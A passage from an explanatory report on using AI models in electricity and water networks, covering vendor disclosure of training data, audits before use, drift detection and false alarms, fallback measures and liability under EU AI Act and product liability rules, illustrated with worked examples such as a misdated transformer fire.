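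The fall in the average is hard to interpret because for 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions, added companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report. Some of the decline is real, however, because several companies stopped disclosing facts they had published earlier.

An operator also cannot conclude from a high score that a developer has disclosed the period its data covers or the known omissions. Twenty of the 100 items concern data, including its sources, size, languages and subject areas, but none specifically covers either of these. The index and the European summary can also give different impressions of the same company. The AI Accountability Lab could not find a summary for four of IBM's models, although its search was preliminary and the documents may exist somewhere less obvious.

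The index found that no company adequately disclosed how much its tests overlap with its training data. If the questions in an engineering test were in a model's training data, its score may lead an operator to overestimate how well it would answer an engineer's new questions.

The index covers only a few large companies. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers a much larger sample. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a model card, with a median length of about 238 words. A card of that length could hold the seven disclosures in the specimen, which take up only about 100 words.

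Erfan and colleagues used a program to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, then counted how often each kind of information appeared.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
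| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% |

An operator that checked only whether the description field contained text would have accepted nearly every AIBOM, although almost all the descriptions were placeholders. The zeros probably arose because the program failed to extract information that was there. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it examined. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have missed information. For the same reason, the 16.74% figure for technical limitations may be too low.

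Developers who documented one aspect of a model tended to document others. Information on technical limitations was available for 49% of models with both a research paper and a named dataset, but only 7% of models with neither. A missing dataset name is therefore a useful warning that other information may be missing too.

About 84% of the models in the sample generate text, and all are public. Neither this study nor the transparency index covers the companies that sell failure models to utilities, so those companies' disclosures could be better or worse. The studies measured what developers disclosed but did not test whether operators who received the information made fewer mistakes.

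### Trade secrets and sensitive network data

Vendors have commercial reasons to disclose little about their data. A competitor that knew exactly which data a company used and how it cleaned them could copy the product more easily. The Commission accepts this concern, and its template asks for less detail about some sources than others. Language model developers may also fear lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

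These reasons do not justify withholding the kind of information in the specimen. It contains no customer names, code or records, and the vendor could give it to buyers under a confidentiality agreement. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although it is weaker evidence for companies whose main advantage is their data. A vendor's contracts may forbid it to identify the utilities that supplied its records, but a description such as "three inland cities" would usually be vague enough to avoid this.

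Security is a stronger objection to disclosure. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that even short-lived measurements, such as voltages and flow rates, can reveal how a system behaves, and that a model trained on them may retain that information in statistical form. A vendor can describe its data without publishing the measurements, but a precise list of gaps can also be dangerous. If a vendor disclosed that its fault detector had no data from a certain substation, an attacker would learn where a fault might go unnoticed.

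Vendors could give different readers different levels of detail. The public could learn which types of equipment and climate the data cover, buyers could see the number of examples of each, and only the utility concerned would receive details of individual sites. The AI Act already divides information between the public, operators and authorities in a similar way. However, outside researchers can't check information that is withheld from them, so the more a vendor keeps confidential, the more an operator depends on the regulator or on its own tests.

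### Gaps that developers do not know about

A vendor can't disclose an omission that it hasn't noticed. The Commission recognises a similar problem for general-purpose models released before August 2025, whose developers may be unable to recover some of the required information despite their best efforts. In that case, the developer must identify the missing information in the summary and justify the omission.

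Even so, a vendor can describe how it obtained its records without knowing what is wrong with them. In the specimen, the vendor might not realise that deleting replaced mains biases the model, but an engineer who read about the deletions could work it out. The vendor also needs no insight to count examples by pipe material, decade and district, and an empty row would show a gap that nobody had looked for.

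It also helps if the vendor writes "unknown" instead of leaving an entry blank. A blank entry for severe frost could mean that there were no winters with severe frost, that the vendor never checked, or that someone forgot to fill in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that developers state explicitly when information is unavailable or a question does not apply.

Disclosure works less well when a vendor builds its product on another company's language model. The vendor can describe the manuals and repair records it added, but it may know no more than the public about the original training text. The European rules do not require it to find out. A company that modifies a general-purpose model enough to become legally responsible for the result only has to summarise the data it added and refer readers to the original developer's summary for the rest.

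## Auditing before use and monitoring during use

An operator can audit a system before use by testing it under the conditions it will operate in, and then monitor whether those conditions still hold. Good documentation of the vendor's data makes both easier, but the operator can start without it.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a utility wants to buy a model that forecasts the next day's peak demand. The utility counts a forecast as an error if it is off by more than 5%. It will rely on the model only in conditions where it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%.

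1. Staff list the conditions of use, such as the range of temperatures, the types of day and a data centre due to open next year. They ask engineers as well as searching the archive, because a list taken only from the archive would have the same gaps.
2. They compare the list with the vendor's training data and count the examples of each condition.
3. They run the model on two recent years that the vendor did not use for training, and count the errors in each group separately.
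4. They ask the vendor to train a copy of the model without the coldest days on record, and test the copy on those days.
5. They set the region of validity and decide what to use outside it.

The invented results below include the highest error rate that is still consistent with each test at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Days in training data | Test days | Errors | Upper limit on error rate | Within the 10% standard |
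|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cold days | 45 | 30 | 0 | 9.5% | Barely |
| Hot days | 190 | 60 | 1 | 7.7% | Yes |
| Public holidays | 82 | 24 | 3 | 29% | No |
| All other days | 2,240 | 616 | 12 | 3.1% | Yes |
| Any day with the data centre running | 0 | 0 | – | Unknown | No |

The model made 16 errors across all 730 test days, a rate of 2.2%. A utility that looked only at this average would have accepted the model for every day of the year, including holidays, when the model missed one peak in eight.

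The withheld cold days test whether the model can extrapolate. If the copy's errors grow as the days get colder, the region of validity should end close to the coldest day tested. A good result is encouraging but covers only cold that has already occurred. The utility usually can't run this test itself because it has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model, so it has to ask for the test before signing the contract.

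Conditions also combine, and five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations, far more than two years of data can cover, so engineers have to pick the ones most likely to strain the network, such as severe cold on a holiday.

The region of validity is most useful as a rule that software can check. For this model, the rule might require a forecast temperature between −5 and 34°C, no public holiday, and less than 50 MW of demand from large customers added since the test. The utility would use its existing method on days that don't meet these conditions. When the vendor updates the model, the utility has to repeat the tests, since the old results apply to the previous version.

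For systems that connect to physical equipment, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing in stages. Operators should start on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations let them repeat tests quickly, and then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. They should test in production only after these stages.

### What 30 clean tests can establish

If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through n tests without an error is (1 − p) to the power n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

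(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 30 clean tests, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The model in the table made no errors on very cold days, yet it could still fail on almost one such day in ten. A single error would have raised the limit to about 15%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the utility would need 300 clean tests, which would take 20 years at 15 very cold days a year. The same rule gives the limit of one pedestrian collision in 17,000 trips on Uber's Tempe route.

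Very cold days also tend to come in spells, so they are not independent. Suppose the 30 days fell in six spells of five days, and the model gets either every day in a spell right or every day wrong. The utility then has six tests instead of 30, and the upper limit is 39%. By its own standard, the utility should not yet rely on the model in severe cold.

The utility can learn more from the same days by recording the size of each error. If forecast errors vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, 30 independent days are enough to estimate the average signed error to within about 0.7 percentage points. A forecast that runs 2% low in the cold would stand out even if it never missed by 5%. But this method estimates typical performance, so it is little help in estimating the risk of a rare, very large miss.

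### What a monitor can measure

Once the system is in use, an operator can track its inputs, its errors or both. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of energy management in microgrids (small grids that can run separately from the main one), describes software that tracks both. The software measures how far recent inputs have moved from earlier ones, and it detects concept drift by checking whether forecast errors exceed a threshold.

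The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common check on inputs, compares two sets of values, such as this winter's temperatures and those in the training data. For each temperature, it calculates the share of days in each set that were that cold or colder, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the shares is too big to be explained by chance. An out-of-distribution alarm checks one case at a time, for instance by measuring how much it differs from the most similar training cases. It can catch an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a July temperature on a day with January's hours of daylight, which might result from a wrong date or a faulty sensor.

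Neither method can detect a change that leaves the inputs alone. Consider again the households that switched to electric heating, so that each degree of cold now adds 30 MW of demand instead of 20 MW. Suppose this winter's temperatures happen to match last winter's exactly:

| Degrees below reference | Days last winter | Days this winter | Extra demand forecast | Actual extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
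| 3 | 10 | 10 | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 300 MW | 450 MW |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no difference at all, and the out-of-distribution alarm does not go off because every day closely resembles days in the training data. But the forecasts are on average 93 MW too low. If the model also used the previous day's demand as an input, an input test might catch the change, because that demand would be higher than before.

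Input tests can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the forecasts. An unusually warm winter, for example, changes the temperature inputs, but the model may still forecast accurately.

Tracking errors avoids both problems, but it requires knowing the outcomes, which are slow to arrive for buried pipes. Until outcomes are known, input tests are often the only warning available.

### False alarms and detection delay

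Every monitor needs a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower threshold catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms.

The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay is often better than it sounds. A standard method called CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for drift. Errors typical of a changed system raise the total, and errors typical of the old system lower it, though never below zero. When the total passes a threshold h, the monitor raises an alarm. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of wireless networks, cites a result that applies when the designer knows what the change would look like. The average time between false alarms then grows roughly as e to the power h, while the delay grows only in proportion to h.

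In the heating example, suppose the random errors have a standard deviation of 200 MW. On a day 15 degrees below the reference, the forecast is 150 MW too low, which adds an average of 150²/(2 × 200²), or 0.28, to the total. With a threshold of 6.9, which allows about one false alarm in 1,000 days, the monitor would raise the alarm after about 25 such days. On days only three degrees below the reference, the shortfall is 30 MW, and a monitor tuned to it would need about 600 days. A utility with mild winters could therefore go years without an alarm and be unprepared for a severe winter.

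Small samples make false alarms more common. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data in which nothing had changed. One was the population stability index, a measure popular in industry, which sorts values into ranges and compares the share in each. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on fewer than two days with 200 cases, and on none with 300. If 50 cases fall into ten ranges, each range should hold about five, but chance alone will often put three or eight in a range. The same applies to a small water utility with 50 inspection results a month.

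The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than half a day of false alarms and detected the largest change on up to 90% of days. Another detector had about as few false alarms but almost never detected the change. Singh also claims that false alarms fall greatly with a stricter threshold for each input, a standard correction for running many tests at once. The detailed results don't support this, because the counts for the three detectors concerned are identical with and without the correction.

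*DriftGuard* (2026) measured delays in detecting changes that affect supply-chain forecasts, which resemble demand forecasts in some respects. A detector based on forecast errors caught 92% of the changes but took 12 days, while statistical tests took six days but raised more false alarms. A combination of detectors caught 97.8% in an average of 4.2 days, and its false alarms would trigger about one unnecessary retraining a month.

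An operator that compares such figures has to check how each study calculated them. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set period after the change, so an alarm on day 19 would be false with a 14-day limit but correct with a 30-day limit. The delay score in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) leaves out changes that the detector missed, so a detector that caught one change in ten immediately and missed the rest would get a perfect score.

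### Drift detection on electricity and water networks

Errors in real demand forecasts also persist. If today's forecast was too low, tomorrow's probably will be too, even when nothing has permanently changed. A monitor designed for independent errors can wrongly flag such a run as drift.

*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) describes a load forecasting system for ISO New England and for PJM, a grid operator in the Mid-Atlantic region. The data cover 14 years in New England and five at PJM, including the 2020 pandemic. The system's drift detector estimates how long errors usually persist, then looks for a shift that this persistence can't explain. An operator who sets the detector's threshold at A will wait at least A days on average for a false alarm, provided the model describes the errors correctly.

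The price is a longer delay. For a shift of a given size, the delay grows in line with:

(ln A)^(1/(1 − 2d))

Here d measures how slowly the influence of past errors fades, from 0 for errors without long memory to just under 0.5 for very persistent ones. If an operator raises A from 100 to 1,000 days to get fewer false alarms, then by this formula the delay grows by a factor of 1.5 if d is 0, 2.25 if d is 0.25, and about 7.6 if d is 0.4.

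A late alarm does less damage than those factors suggest. Nikseresht shows that the extra squared error that builds up before the alarm depends on A but not on d or the size of the shift. With A at 365 days, the extra error is about as much as 12 ordinary days produce. This is probably because a model built on the assumption that errors persist corrects its next forecast for the latest ones, so it adjusts to part of the shift before the detector confirms it.

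The complete system's average percentage error was 15.7% lower in New England and 10.3% lower at PJM than that of the best of ten other methods. This improvement can't be attributed to the detector alone, because the system also models how slowly buildings warm up and cool down. As in the French study, the forecasts used actual temperatures, which makes the results look better than they would in real use.

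In water networks, a change in sensor data may itself signal an emergency. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) treats a leak as concept drift because it permanently changes the pattern of sensor readings. To reduce false alarms, the method first issues a warning, then cancels it if no alarm follows within a set time. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) monitors chlorine, which reacts with many contaminants. Its method has to distinguish contamination from a sensor that has started to read consistently too high or too low, and it outperformed other methods on two realistic networks. A monitor that adapted to contamination as if it were a sensor fault would stop reporting it, which could be dangerous.

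### After an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. Staff should check the data feed first, because a broken sensor needs repair, not a new model. If the readings are right, the operator has several options, and the best one depends largely on how long the decision can wait.

Abstention suits decisions that can wait, such as which pipe to replace next. A grid operator needs tomorrow's demand forecast on time, so if the model abstains, another method or a person has to supply the figure immediately. A single event can also trigger requests for help from hundreds of machines at once, as it did with the Waymo vehicles in San Francisco.

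Widening the range around a forecast keeps the system running and lets the operator hold more reserve capacity, but the operator must widen the range for the right quantity. A pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, can run out, so the total error over the day matters as well as the error in each hour. Suppose each hourly forecast has a typical error of 100 MW. If the 24 errors are independent, they add up to about 490 megawatt-hours over the day. If they all go in the same direction, they add up to 2,400 megawatt-hours. In Nikseresht's tests, reserves planned to allow for persistent errors breached the plant's energy limit on 4.1% of days in New England and 8.5% at PJM. Plans that left out the links between hours breached it on 36.7% and 57.5% of days.

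Human review helps most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as the date a data centre will open, and may add little when the reviewer sees only the model's inputs and answer. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

### Retraining on a brief disturbance

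Retraining can fix stale data, but it can create a new error if the change is temporary. Suppose a strike closes a steelworks for three weeks and reduces demand by 300 MW. The monitor correctly raises an alarm, and on the last day of the strike the utility retrains its model on the previous 30 days. The strike covers 21 of those days, so the model learns a level of demand about 210 MW below normal. When the steelworks reopens, the new model's forecast will be too low by that amount, while the old model's would have been right.

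Waiting also has drawbacks, as the French lockdown showed. It is hard to tell a lasting break from a passing run of errors, and standard statistics can mislead. Nikseresht proves that, given enough data, a common criterion for choosing the number of breaks will almost certainly detect breaks that never happened if it ignores the persistence of errors. An operator that discarded all records from before each supposed break would lose years of useful examples.

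An operator can limit the risk by keeping the old model and testing the new one on days from before, during and after the disturbance. It can also label the unusual period in the archive so that later training can leave it out. If the operator knows the cause, it may not need to retrain. For the steelworks, subtracting 300 MW from the forecast until the strike ends would be enough.

The leak detector raises a similar concern because it retrains its model after an alarm, using either readings from the warning period or 500 readings taken after the alarm. Retraining prepares the model to detect the next leak, but it also makes the model treat readings from the leaking network as normal. If the crew misses the first alarm, the retrained model can't be relied on to repeat it, so operators need a separate record of open alarms.

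Even timely retraining may only partly restore a model's accuracy. In *DriftGuard*, shifts of more than 30% raised the forecast error to 0.217 on the study's scale. Retraining reduced it to 0.098, which was still well above its original level.

### Monitoring and fallback in the joint guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD’s ACSC covers most of these measures, but it leaves the numbers to the operator.

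| Subject | Advice | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | List all AI components and everything that depends on them, and watch their inputs and outputs | Which changes and errors to test for |
| Logging | Record inputs, outputs and times, and make the AI system's actions distinguishable from those of people and other machines | How long to keep the records |
| Thresholds | Define safe operating limits, and return to a non-AI system when performance falls below a set level | The level |
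| Fallback | Be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and write down how to bypass or replace the AI system | How often staff should practise |
| Limits on use | Restrict AI control of equipment without a person in the loop | Which actions need approval |

The guidance illustrates monitoring with a system that predicts when equipment will need to be out of service. A statistical check looks for outliers among the predictions, and a log stores the data for later analysis. The check would catch a sudden absurd prediction but not a model that keeps predicting the usual number of failures while the real number doubles, so the operator also has to compare predictions with outcomes.

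CISA and ASD's ACSC also tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose five of a utility's 1,000 transformers are about to fail. A model that catches 80% of failing transformers and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones will flag four failing transformers and about 20 sound ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. If staff start to ignore the alarms, the model's good detection rate will do little to prevent failures.

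The agencies advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because staff who act on a hallucination could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. This advice doesn't depend on any test score, so a better model does not automatically qualify. The advice does not rule out using LLMs to search manuals or summarise outage reports, but an engineer may base a safety decision on a summary without checking the original.

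Falling back to manual operation works only if staff can still run the equipment themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill. In *Load-Bearing*, a study of American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene. They want operators to add safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

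The older method used as a fallback may also share the data gap that caused the model to fail. If an operator's neural network fails in record cold, searching the archive for similar days will do no better, because the archive contains none. An audit should therefore test the fallback under the same difficult conditions as the model.

### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

More detailed American guidance is in preparation. On 7 April 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept note for a "profile" that would apply its general AI risk management framework to critical infrastructure. The note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists examples of features that could make AI systems more trustworthy. In one, staff or software check a plant-monitoring system for changes in the environment "outside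 verified regions of validity". In another, an optimisation system loses performance gradually in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors, instead of failing without warning.

The first example would connect the audit to the monitoring, since an operator can detect a departure from the tested range only if somebody has recorded that range. But the note is a plan for guidance and contains no procedure for setting the range, no minimum number of tests and no limit on errors. Sheh and Stanley intend the profile to cover rigorous testing, fail-safe operation, old equipment and differences in resources. NIST's *Concept Note*, the project's web page, invites operators and vendors to join a mailing list and discussion group to give their views.

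No draft appears to have followed by early December 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. The title matches new federal terminology. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, a presidential order of 29 September required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning.

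### Who can carry out an audit

The operator, the vendor and an outside auditor each lack something that a good audit needs.

| Auditor | Access | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows its own network and records, but rarely sees the training data | Staff time and test equipment for every product | No product to sell, but staff may defend a purchase they recommended |
| Vendor | Has the model and training data, but knows little about the buyer's network | Low per customer, because many tests serve all buyers | Weak, since a good result helps sales |
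| Third party | Sees only what both sides agree to share | A fee, plus time from the operator and vendor | Potentially strong, but weaker if the vendor chooses and pays it |

CISA and ASD's ACSC let operators either conduct regular security audits or obtain proof that the vendor has done so. Relying on the vendor's audits may be reasonable for security flaws in a product that is the same everywhere, but it works less well for data gaps, because a model can pass every test in the cities where the vendor tested it and fail in another. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary business computing, so an outside auditor has few agreed criteria for operational technology.

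Dividing the work between the vendor and an outside auditor can make up for some of these weaknesses. The operator could give the vendor the inputs for several hundred past cases and send the outcomes only to the auditor, who would score the vendor's predictions by group. The vendor could not adjust its model to fit the outcomes, and the auditor would not need the model or the training data. This works only if the outcomes are not public. Large grid operators publish their demand data, for example, so a vendor may already have trained on it.

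Small utilities are in the weakest position because much of the cost of an audit is the same whatever the utility's size. If an audit costs $100,000, a utility with 500,000 customers pays 20 cents per customer, and one with 3,000 pays about $33. The small utility also has fewer past failures to test the model on. If it has records of only ten bursts and the model detects them all, it still can't rule out that the model misses a quarter of all bursts.

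Ten small utilities that use the same product could share an auditor and combine their test cases. If each contributed 30 error-free tests of the same condition, the upper limit on the error rate would fall from about 10% to 1%, but only if their networks are similar and their cases independent. Each utility would still have to check conditions specific to its own network. One that can't afford even that could limit the model to ranking routine work and keep its existing method for decisions that affect safety.

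## Who answers for errors caused by data gaps

An audit can reveal a data gap, but it doesn't settle who should have looked for it or who is liable if nobody did. Several organisations usually share the work of building, installing and running an AI system. Each sees different data, and they can all miss the same error.

### A transformer with the wrong date

In 1998 a utility took over a neighbouring town's network and found that many transformer records were missing. Staff entered 1998 wherever they had no installation date. Years later the utility bought software that ranks its 10,000 transformers by risk of failure, and crews now replace the top 200 each year. One transformer in the town dated from 1971, but the register listed it as 1998, so the software ranked it only 2,300th. It caught fire one January night. The fire put a resident in hospital, destroyed her car and damaged a bakery,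 and 3,000 homes lost power for nine hours.

| Organisation | What it knew | What it could have checked | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model relies heavily on installation dates, and the training data came from utilities with complete registers | How the ranking changes when some dates are wrong | Its contract with the vendor, and injury claims if the model was a defective component |
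| Vendor | Two earlier customers had also used placeholder dates | Whether suspiciously many transformers share a date | Its contract with the utility, injury claims, and the EU AI Act if the system is high-risk |
| Integrator, which connected the software to the register | 1,400 of the town's 1,900 transformers had the same date | Whether the dates were real, by asking the utility | Its contract, and the AI Act if it substantially changed a high-risk system |
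| Operator | It had taken over incomplete records | The dates on the transformers' nameplates | Its licence, national negligence law, and the AI Act if the system is high-risk |
| Regulator | The town had more outages than the rest of the network | Failure rates by district | Parliament and the courts, though it would rarely pay compensation |

The operator's check was the easiest. If half of the placeholder dates were badly wrong, comparing five of them at random with the equipment nameplates would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one bad date. But the operator had no particular reason to check, because it did not know how heavily the model relied on dates. The developer knew this but had never seen the register. Only the vendor knew that other customers had made the same mistake.

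### Whether a maintenance model is high-risk

Under the AI Act, the vendor would normally be the "provider" and the utility the "deployer". Most of their duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III, point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's recitals (European Union, 2024), a safety component, such as a system that monitors water pressure, directly protects infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without it.

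The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the definition. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the vendor, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance, with no bearing on safety, do not count. But a system counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety.

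Both sides in the transformer case could use this text. The vendor would say that its software helps plan maintenance budgets, and the injured resident would point to the fire. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page based on its draft guidelines, favour the vendor.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of water |
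| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | The same |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None given beyond its link to critical functions |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems keep working independently |
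| Warning to a grid control centre of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | There is no direct link to harm, though errors can affect grid stability |

On this reading, most of the predictive systems discussed so far, including demand forecasts and failure models, fall outside the high-risk rules. The reasoning has two weak points. First, the Commission argues that a wrong outage warning does not create an outage. This is true of false alarms, but the argument does not cover failures that the system may miss because of a data gap. Second, the Commission excludes some maintenance systems because the infrastructure can function without them, although the recital treats that as a normal feature of safety components. The Commission itself compares a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges to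 an emergency button, which is not needed for a bridge's daily operation.

The better argument for excluding maintenance models is that other safeguards remain. That argument fails if a utility cancels routine inspections because it trusts the model's ranking. The model then becomes the main protection against the failure of an ageing transformer, but its classification still depends largely on the vendor's stated purpose.

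The law here is unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The law firm reads the draft as setting narrow criteria for high-risk status.

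An operator or integrator that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The Omnibus then requires the original vendor to cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. In the transformer case, those limitations would include the trouble with placeholder dates. But the duty to cooperate disappears if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a single sentence in the product's terms could keep this information from the organisation that needs it.

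### Duties during use

Suppose the software is high-risk after all, perhaps because it also advises the control room on shutting down lines. Article 26 then sets the operator's duties. The version in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control them
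- monitor the system and pass information on its performance to the vendor where relevant
- stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk, even when used as instructed
- keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months

Under the duty on input data, the utility, which controls its own register, would bear much of the blame for the false dates. The vendor remains responsible for the training data. This division follows the distinction between reference data and training data, and makes each side responsible for the data it can correct.

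The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for failures that develop slowly. A transformer that the model ranks as safe may burn three years later. By then, a utility that kept its logs for only six months can no longer show how the model ranked the transformer or which date it used. A "suitable period" for predicting transformer failures should be years, though the utility could argue that six months was enough.

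Article 72 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. A vendor that learned of placeholder dates from two customers would have to consider whether other customers had the same problem. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and requires it to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Vendors can therefore adapt their plans to their products, but one may compare errors by district while another tracks only the average.

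The vendor also depends on what its customers report. If a crew replaces the burnt transformer without reading its nameplate, the utility will record that a relatively young transformer failed. The vendor might even retrain the model on that record, making it treat transformers from 1998 as unreliable.

### When the duties begin

The classification rules and Article 26, like the documentation duties, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they can have little effect on infrastructure until the classification rules apply.

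Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which would include systems for a publicly run water service if it counts as an authority.

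This exemption could discourage vendors from fixing stale data. The text does not specify whether retraining a model on new records is a significant change of design. A vendor that fears losing the exemption would have a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even as it becomes less accurate each year.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the vendor has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure to the national authority that supervises products on the market, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents.

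The error doesn't have to cause the harm directly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, leading a doctor to overlook an illness. A transformer that crews ignore because of its low ranking is a similar case.

The nine-hour power cut would probably not count as an irreversible disruption, since a spare transformer restores the supply. Under the draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it contaminates water or soil, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or disables a substation that takes years to replace. If the missed failure had destroyed a large transmission transformer with a three-year delivery time, the two-day deadline could apply. The resident's hospital stay, however, fits the draft's description of serious harm to health.

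Even so, vendors of AI for electricity and water might not have to report infrastructure disruption under the AI Act, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes it. Under Article 73, vendors of Annex III systems who are already subject to equivalent reporting rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. The European Commission's draft guidance applies this exemption to all the infrastructure sectors in point 2 of Annex III, because two other EU laws already require reports there. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the same interpretation of the draft.

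The wording of the article is narrower than that reading. It exempts vendors that are themselves subject to equivalent rules, and a software company that sells to utilities may not be. The utility is the one that has to report, and the two sets of rules might miss this fire:

- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires a report within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could do so. A nine-hour cut to 3,000 homes may be too small.
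- The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Its definition of an incident concerns data and services that depend on network and information systems. An old transformer that burns while every computer works normally is a poor fit.

Where a utility does report, the authority will learn about the model only if the utility has traced the failure back to it.

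Some errors may still be reportable because they infringe fundamental rights. The draft gives the example of a maintenance system that ranks pipe replacements using a variable linked to the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods, and so delays safe water for disadvantaged groups. Missing records could have the same effect if they are concentrated in poor districts. But the example assumes that a maintenance model can be high-risk, and the Commission's later examples generally put such models outside that category. Vendors cannot know whether they have to report such errors unless the final guidelines resolve this conflict.

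### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities impose fines, but the injured resident wants compensation. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises the directive that governs such claims. The directive covers damage to people, not companies, from products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The vendor's liability is strict, so the resident doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

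*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that products now include stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems. This covers the vendor's ranking software but not the utility's register, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The utility therefore cannot be liable as a manufacturer for a false date in the register, though it may be liable for negligence under national law.

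One missed failure does not prove a defect, since every ranking leaves out some transformers that later fail. The resident would have a better argument if she could show that the software accepted 1,400 identical dates without a warning, although the vendor had seen the same problem twice before. To show this, she needs the vendor's records. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) helps her in three steps:

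1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
3. If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

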